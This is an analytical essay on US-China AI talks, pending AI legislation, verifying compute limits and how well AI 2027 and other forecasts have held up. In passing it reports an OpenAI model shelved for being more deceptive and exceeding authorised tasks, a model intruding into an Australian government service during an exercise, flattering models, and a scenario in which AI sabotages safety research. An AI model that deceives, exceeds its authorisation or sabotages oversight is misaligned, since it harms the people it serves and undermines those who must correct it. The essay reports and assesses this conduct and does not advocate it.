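Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, instructed their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The first dialogue took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in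 *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Trump and Xi accepted the idea within a week, at a summit in Washington. Both governments announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. The main difference was the name of the technology, which the White House now calls "super intelligence".

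The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged coordination on safety risks and human control of AI, but mentions no agreement about military decisions. The military agreement is weaker evidence than the September one until both governments publish the same text.

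The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen meeting (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its rule restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips. The rule costs American suppliers business, so it is better evidence of rivalry than the statements are of cooperation. It is not conclusive, because a government that hoped to bargain from strength would also protect its lead. Bessent argued in May that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead.

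### What an alert channel would need

Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Without shared criteria, one side could mistake an AI agent's break-in for a deliberate attack by the other government.

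The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. They exchange short, standardised messages about arms control around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) identifies a weakness in the comparison: the superpowers owned their missiles and knew what they were doing with them, but private companies build frontier AI, and some recent hacking incidents are known only because the companies reported them.

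OpenAI has disclosed that during an exercise in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If a US company's model did the same to a Chinese ministry, the US government could promptly warn China only if the company had noticed the intrusion and reported it. An alert channel between the two governments therefore needs domestic rules that require companies to report incidents.

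The best evidence that the channel works would be a prompt alert about an embarrassing incident that the other side had not detected. After the break-ins of 2026, two years without an alert would suggest that nobody was using it, although the governments might be keeping alerts secret.

### Rules at home

A government also cannot keep a promise to limit AI training unless it can impose the limit on its own companies. Three serious proposals are before Congress, but none is law yet. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

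| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Power over the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | None specified |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None specified |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, tested before internal or external use | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in inputs such as computing power |

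The SAFE AI Act matters most for cooperation because it covers models that a company uses only internally and could restrict automated AI research. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately after the act became law, but most of its measures would start 18 months later. If it became law in mid-2027, those measures would apply from about the end of 2028, which is also Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research.

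Congress is far from certain to pass AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Meanwhile, the administration has acted without Congress. It has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so the first evidence of compliance is due within weeks.

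The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is already binding, presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties. China's interim measures of 2023 require security assessments and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, but exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public. Neither law caps the size of a training run, but both could help a later agreement by giving officials practice in demanding information from developers.

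### What OpenAI's delay shows

In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

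OpenAI probably lost sales by delaying the release, so the delay was more than a gesture. But customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a company with no interest in cooperation might have held it back too. The decision is therefore about as likely in a race as in a slowdown. It is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product, which helps in judging how safely companies race but not whether they will stop racing. A company that shelves a release can also keep using the model internally, and in *AI 2027* internal use drives the race.

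A company would send a clearer signal if it held back a model that had passed its product tests, saying the model would speed up AI research too much. The signal would be clearer still if the company also stopped training, named the conditions for resuming, and let outsiders check. If a rival did the same, ordinary product caution would no longer explain their decisions.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement does not bind them, although it would embarrass a chief executive who signed it and later opposed such tools.

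A company's lobbying is stronger evidence of its sincerity than its signature on an agreement. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft the company circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft is not conclusive evidence of what Anthropic wants, since a company could favour a weaker bill because it had a better chance of passing.

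Competition law may also discourage joint restraint, since rivals who agree to delay products can look like a cartel. A bipartisan bill described by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) would let AI companies share information about security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. A law that let companies coordinate a pause would be a much stronger sign that the government wanted one.

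### Whether inspectors could verify a training limit

Inspectors would have to find the chips, work out what they were computing and judge whether the resulting models were dangerous. They can partly do the first of these but can hardly do the other two.

Enforcing a limit on large training runs does not require finding every chip. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the Centre for Future Generations' threshold for a powerful model. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second (an assumed rate, about 40 per cent of the chip's peak), a run that reaches the limit takes 29 million chip-days. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years, and one the size of Huawei's Horinger centre would need about a year. All the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 could do it in about six weeks if their owners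 could pool them.

Small sites are therefore tolerable for a while, but the total across sites matters, and better algorithms would shorten all these times. Manufacturers' records may not be enough to establish that total. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, told Bloomberg earlier this year that he had counted every chip the company shipped to one customer, Megaspeed. In December he told Congress he had been unaware that chips were being diverted to China through Megaspeed, Hashim and colleagues report.

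Inspectors could verify a complete shutdown more easily than a ban on certain training runs, because a working data centre gives off heat whatever its chips are computing. To enforce a ban, they would have to tell forbidden training runs from permitted work such as serving customers, and the monitoring devices that Plan A relies on for this are not ready. But a complete shutdown would also stop the AI services that businesses now use, so governments are least likely to accept it.

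Methods for evaluating the models are also immature. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in one proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. American and Chinese inspectors would need methods that both governments trusted. A joint trial of monitoring devices in one working data centre would be an early sign of progress, and a government that only wanted to appear cooperative would have little reason to pay for it.

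### How officials read ambiguous evidence

Even a good indicator helps only if the officials who see it can interpret it. RAND tests this in its "Day After" exercises, in which participants advise the US president during an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company wanted direct government support because it had crossed a threshold it claimed represented AGI.

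Participants could not be sure that either claim was technically sound, and their recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct Chinese AI, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured faster, more aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

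The exercises cannot show how often real officials would choose each course. Participants discussed options presented by their simulated staffs, while a real president would also face allies, markets and voters. But the disagreement is consistent with Bayes' rule, since advisers with different prior beliefs can read the same ambiguous report and disagree about whether to race or seek a deal.

The same problem would affect an offer to cooperate. If China proposed a pause after such a report, some advisers would see a chance to avoid disaster, while others would see a trick to catch up. Inspections could help them decide, but a government could not set them up during a crisis that left it only weeks to act. Participants therefore wanted the government to develop its own ability to assess frontier AI, both at home and abroad, before a crisis began.

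### What to watch until the end of 2028

The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Published criteria for incident alerts would be stronger evidence of cooperation than another promise to keep AI under human control, which would add little to the two they have already made. The table lists observations that would be informative by the end of 2028. The observations that favour a slowdown would tend to appear together, so two of them should not count as twice the evidence.

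| Observation | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each country admits the other's inspectors to a working data centre, even for a trial | Negotiated slowdown | A racing government would risk exposing its work |
| Both countries give regulators power to limit training and use it on a leading company | Negotiated slowdown | The limit costs each of them part of its lead |
| Rival companies stop training together and let outsiders check | Negotiated slowdown | Product caution would not explain it |
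| Either government hides a serious incident that the other later discovers | Race | It valued secrecy above the agreement |
| A government directs several companies' computing power to one secret project | Race | A slowdown needs rivals to see what is being trained |
| A company relaxes a safety requirement because a rival has released a stronger model | Race | Competition has outweighed its own tests |
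| More statements, summits or talks without published criteria | Neither | They cost a racing government almost nothing |
| One company delays a model that failed its tests | Neither | Ordinary caution is enough to explain it |
| New chip controls while talks continue | Neither, or weakly a race | They fit both rivalry and bargaining from strength |
| A major AI accident | Neither, until governments respond | It could frighten them into a deal or into seizing control of the technology |

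## How well scenarios and forecasts have held up

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so readers can now compare its first 20 months with events. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and updated the grades in August. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reviewed the scenario after one year in *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Neither review is fully independent, because the first is a self-assessment and FutureSearch had contributed its own, slower forecast to the original timelines work.

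### What *AI 2027* got right and wrong

The AI Futures Project converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 0.65. One of the worst results was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5 per cent, which was less than a fifth of the expected gain.

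The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the graders averaged within categories first. This made their scenario look worse than using the mean (0.75) or the median (0.84) of the individual predictions.

In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9. By then it had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks for mid-2025. That removed the SWE-bench miss, so part of the improvement may come from the change in grading.

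| Area | Held up | Missed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Coding agents that save hours of work; hacking skill as a by-product of training in coding | SWE-bench score; AI's effect on the speed of research; a leader 3–9 months ahead of its rivals (0–2 months in early 2026) | Superhuman coder in March 2027 |
| Money | OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion, against $18 billion predicted | A $500 billion valuation in June 2025, which came in October | Revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company in 2026 |
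| Politics | Pentagon contracts with AI companies; Chinese models about seven months behind, against six predicted | China merging its AI projects in mid-2026; a rise in public concern on the chosen survey | Chinese theft of the leading model in February 2027 |
| Alignment and security | Models that flatter their users | Companies secure against criminal gangs and insiders | A model that sabotages safety research in late 2027 |

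The hacking prediction is the most impressive success because it explained how the skill would arise. *AI 2027* described a model that became good at hacking through the same training that taught it to write code and browse the web. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers, and attributed this skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic then limited access to the model to about 40 organisations. In the scenario, a company also keeps a dangerous model to itself, but not until January 2027.

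Other matches are looser. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to drop certain restrictions, and a federal judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch compares this with a passage in which the fictional company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. But the leading company and the government are on good terms at that stage of the story, so a stricter grader could count the quarrel as a miss. Anyone who searches the news for resemblances afterwards will find some, and FutureSearch's reviewer admits that he cannot measure how many details of a story came true.

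Several correct predictions are also weak evidence because other accounts would have predicted the same things. Clumsy personal assistants and Pentagon contracts fit the normal technology view as well as they fit *AI 2027*. The scenario's developers use written rules to train their models, but *AI 2027* acknowledges that such rules already existed when it was published.

Whether some alignment predictions came true depends on how their terms are defined. The writers expected no incident in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots abused or threatened users unprompted. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted, but Grok's was only partly prompted, so the graders left the question open. Security was similarly hard to grade because OpenAI and Anthropic may protect their model weights adequately,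 but neither is secure against its own AI agents, and the security scale that the story uses was not written with such agents in mind.

The scenario's largest political error so far concerns China. FutureSearch noted China's absence in April 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project conceded that Beijing had apparently not consolidated the country's AI companies or given priority to acquiring computing power. The error matters because the Chinese threat is the main reason for not pausing later in the scenario. However, the American companies are closer together than the scenario assumed, so competition among them could create much of the same pressure not to pause.

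### The forecasters' revised dates

The AI Futures Project also uses the pace to estimate new dates. In the story, coding becomes fully automated about 1.75 years after publication. At a pace of 0.75, that takes 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years, which moves the date to August 2027. At a pace of 0.6, the date moves to early 2028.

This calculation assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. It also cannot refute the scenario by itself. At a pace of 0.1, the same milestone would arrive in 2042, and a defender could still call the scenario on track but slow. It would be sensible for the writers to announce beforehand a pace below which they would abandon the scenario instead of extending its timeline.

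Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland base their own forecasts on more than the pace of progress. The table shows the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, taken from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the later updates. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
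|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected the timelines model and took account of evidence that AI tools slowed programmers |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Events were slower than the story; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model gave AI less credit for speeding up research before coding is fully automated |
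| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Time horizons grew faster; coding agents became much more useful |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on programmers' speed and company revenue |

In April, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of Kokotajlo's change came from relaxing his requirement for an automated coder. He had assumed it would need to succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, which at his estimate of four months per doubling brings the date forward by about six months. That is about a third of his whole revision, and it involved no new measurement of the trend.

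The August update added a method that readers can check by hand. It starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at full automation. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

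The present speed-up is the least reliable input to the forecast. METR measured a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey gave a factor of 4. If the true figure were 1.2, the forecast would put full automation in May 2029, and if it were 1.04, in spring 2030.

Kokotajlo became more confident because this method agreed with two others, one based on time horizons and one on revenue. That agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three track the progress of the same few companies' coding agents. The forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland saw the result of the simple calculation before he set his own inputs for the fuller version.

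### Sound updating or a claim that cannot fail

A forecaster who revises dates in response to evidence is doing the job properly, and revisions in both directions are a good sign. If people can predict that the next revision will be to a later date, the forecaster should already have made it.

Kokotajlo's record between 2022 and early 2026 comes close to that fault, because his expected date for AGI receded about as fast as time passed. In December 2022 he expected AGI in 2027, between four and five years away. In January 2026 he expected it at the end of 2030, still almost five years away. The April revision broke the pattern by putting AGI about three and a quarter years away. His forecast has moved much further since 2018, when his median was about 2070.

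Evidence can count against these forecasts, but it may take years to arrive. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, gives a 60 per cent chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. If a sceptic gives 10 per cent for the later date and the milestone has not arrived by then, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and Halstead 20 per cent. The odds would therefore shift towards the sceptic by a factor of 4.5, which would not be decisive even after an eight-year wait.

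Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project added this condition because its members had not agreed on whether to allow for government intervention. The condition makes the forecasts clearer but harder to prove wrong, since almost any new regulation or power shortage could explain a late arrival. The forecasters could reduce this problem by listing now which events would void the forecast.

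Much of the rest depends on judgement. In another post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland says that, apart from the model's inputs, the biggest difference between his view and Kokotajlo's on coding automation is their intuition about where present progress leads. FutureSearch also moved its forecast for a superhuman coder, from 2032 to 2031, after a year in which Kokotajlo and Lifland had first moved towards its position and then away from it. These revisions are a sound record of when and why people changed their minds, but they do not show that anyone has found a reliable method.

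### How other forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated long-term dangers and made short-range predictions. The institute graded some of the short-range predictions in 2025. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the AI progress that later occurred.

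| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, the general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the specialists despite their better general forecasting records. The table covers only four questions, and the errors on them are related, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have missed all four. The results are still a reason not to defer to superforecasters about AI just because they do well on elections and wars.

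Experts in the institute's later survey, from 2025, were sharply divided over whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave it an 81 per cent chance, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

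People closer to the AI safety community predicted benchmark results more accurately than others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) reviews the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass workers at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
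| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about threefold, so nobody could correct their other forecasts just by adding or subtracting a year. The revenue error was partly due to a starting figure that was several months old.

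The group also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. It gave 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 for model autonomy and 30 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, with lower scores being better. These three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. Three forecasts are too few to prove much, but they contrast with the good forecasts on benchmarks.

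Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. One year of test scores therefore did not show whose long-range view was better. A person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace workers.

Commentators have started to grade themselves too. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 year-ahead predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. A 48 per cent hit rate would be poor for obvious predictions and excellent for long shots, and readers cannot tell how good it is here because the predictions did not include probabilities.

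*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to hold on to a preferred conclusion.

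Kokotajlo's best-known success is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the previous four years. Alexander is not an independent judge, because he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*. People also remember the 2021 scenario because it did well, so a fair test would include the scenarios from that year that have been forgotten.

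### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, because the detail must happen in addition to everything else. But a detail often makes the story easier to believe by supplying a cause. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though its scenario required an invasion as well as a suspension.

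The same problem grows with every step of a long scenario. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole scenario is about 11 per cent likely. At 90 per cent per step, it is about 35 per cent likely. A reader who finds each step convincing can easily become too confident in the ending.

The 11 per cent is the probability of only one route to the ending, and there may be others. If eight more routes each had a 4 per cent chance (invented figures), and only one of the nine could happen, the ending would have a probability of 43 per cent, although no single route would be more likely than 11 per cent. In *AI 2027*, for example, people could lose control of AI without any theft by China. Critics who pick out one implausible event weaken the story, but to cast doubt on the ending they also have to show that it depends on that event.

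Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario gives other people something definite to disagree with. Writing one can also expose problems that are easy to miss in a general argument, as the team found when it could not make the politics of a safer ending believable.

A scenario can therefore be useful without being probable. A company that reads about spies copying a model through an insider's account may improve its controls, which will also help against a criminal or a rogue AI agent. The benefit depends on how many other futures the precaution covers, so it would be much smaller if the company prepared only for theft in February 2027. Lifland also values scenarios because they feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument does, but the same effect leads people to overestimate how likely they are.

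### Experiments on scenario planning

Psychologists have tested whether working with scenarios improves judgement, and the results depend on what they measure. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked management students for ranges they expected to contain various uncertain quantities. Their ranges were generally wider after they had worked with scenarios. This is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow, but a range can also be too wide.

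Philip Tetlock found that imagining scenarios in detail can distort experts' forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts think through different ways a situation could develop, such as the possible break-up of Canada. As they imagined each path in more detail, they gave it a higher probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters. They could see how almost anything might happen, so they gave too much weight to too many possibilities.

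In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made management students less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved the quality of the students' decisions, as measured in the experiment. The researchers did not test whether the students predicted events more accurately.

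These results are compatible, because scenarios seem to help people who are too sure of one future but worsen the probability estimates of people who already consider many. Most participants in two of the three projects were students, so the effects may differ in size in a ministry. Planners can easily guard against the problem Tetlock identified by estimating the probabilities before they write the stories and checking afterwards that any revised probabilities still add up to 100 per cent.

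### Which signals are robust, and who produces them

Sarma and colleagues at RAND rate six kinds of evidence about when AGI might arrive. They rate how consistent and independent each kind is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
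| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants are unrepresentative |
| Continued gains from larger models | Medium | A change in methods or tests could break the trend |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record; small changes to inputs move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree and the speed of adoption is unclear |

The high rating for shifts in forecast dates is the most questionable. Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues treat this as agreement between independent methods. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to the same error in many forecasts. The methods are also not fully independent, because participants in prediction markets read the surveys and models, and everyone watches the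 same product launches.

Commercial interests can also compromise the tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public ranking, but released a different version. Outside testers often get lower scores than developers report.

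Forecasting has similar ties on a smaller scale. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, reviewed the 421 forecasters' results together with the AI Futures Project, whose view of AI the survey was partly designed to track. AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of RAND's report, although RAND's researchers directed the work and checked the citations. A mistake shared by this small group could therefore appear in several reports without being reviewed by anyone who had a reason to look for it, though none of this shows that the results are wrong.

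### Forecasts that change what they describe

Reflexivity occurs when a published forecast changes the behaviour it describes, and therefore the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for joint planning, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because any firm that progressed more slowly than the law predicted would fall behind its competitors.

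*AI 2027* has had enough readers to influence events. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to a post from the AI Futures Project. An official who finds the story convincing might try to slow AI down, or might decide that the United States has to win the race, so the scenario could make either of its endings more likely.

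A scenario that warns of a disaster is hard to grade, because it will look wrong if governments heed the warning and prevent the disaster. But forecasters can also claim that their warning worked when the disaster was never going to happen. To tell the two cases apart, a grader would need evidence beyond readership figures that the forecast changed a decision, such as official minutes or a law's stated reasons.

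### Standards for judging a scenario

Forecasters should give each claim a date, a probability and a clear standard for judging whether it came true. They should also keep old versions of the forecast, explain each change, and have someone with no stake in the result grade it. Exploratory scenarios aren't meant as predictions, so the test is whether events stay within the range they cover as a set. Forecasters and scenario writers should both name observations that would count against their work.

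| Framework | Claims that events can contradict | Probabilities | Revisions and results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Many, with dates | In its separate forecasts | Public revisions with reasons; graded by its writers and by a former contributor |
| *AI 2040* | Many, but mostly conditional on a deal in 2029 | Estimates for each plan | Too early to grade |
| AI as normal technology | Few; strong AGI within about ten years would defeat it | None for the main claim | A jointly held prediction about AI and scientific discovery has already failed |
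| Government Office for Science | Scores for 2030 that need exact measures | None, by design | A 2026 edition replaced the 2023 set; Slow Burn's limit on discovery already fails in mathematics |
| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD | Described levels of capability in 2030 | None | Leading systems have passed the level of the slowest scenario |
| Centre for Future Generations | Numerical thresholds and yearly projections | None | Readers can grade the projections as each year ends |
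| Pavel and colleagues, RAND | Almost none, because AGI has no date | None | Useful for preparation but not open to scoring |

*AI 2027* has the longest list of known errors largely because it made the most claims that could be wrong. The lack of a comparable list for the RAND scenarios is not evidence that they are more accurate. Progress in AI made the least capable future in the British 2023 set out of date within three years, and the least capable one in the 2026 set partly out of date within six months. Officials who use the current set should therefore test their plans against something faster than Slow Burn before testing them against anything slower.
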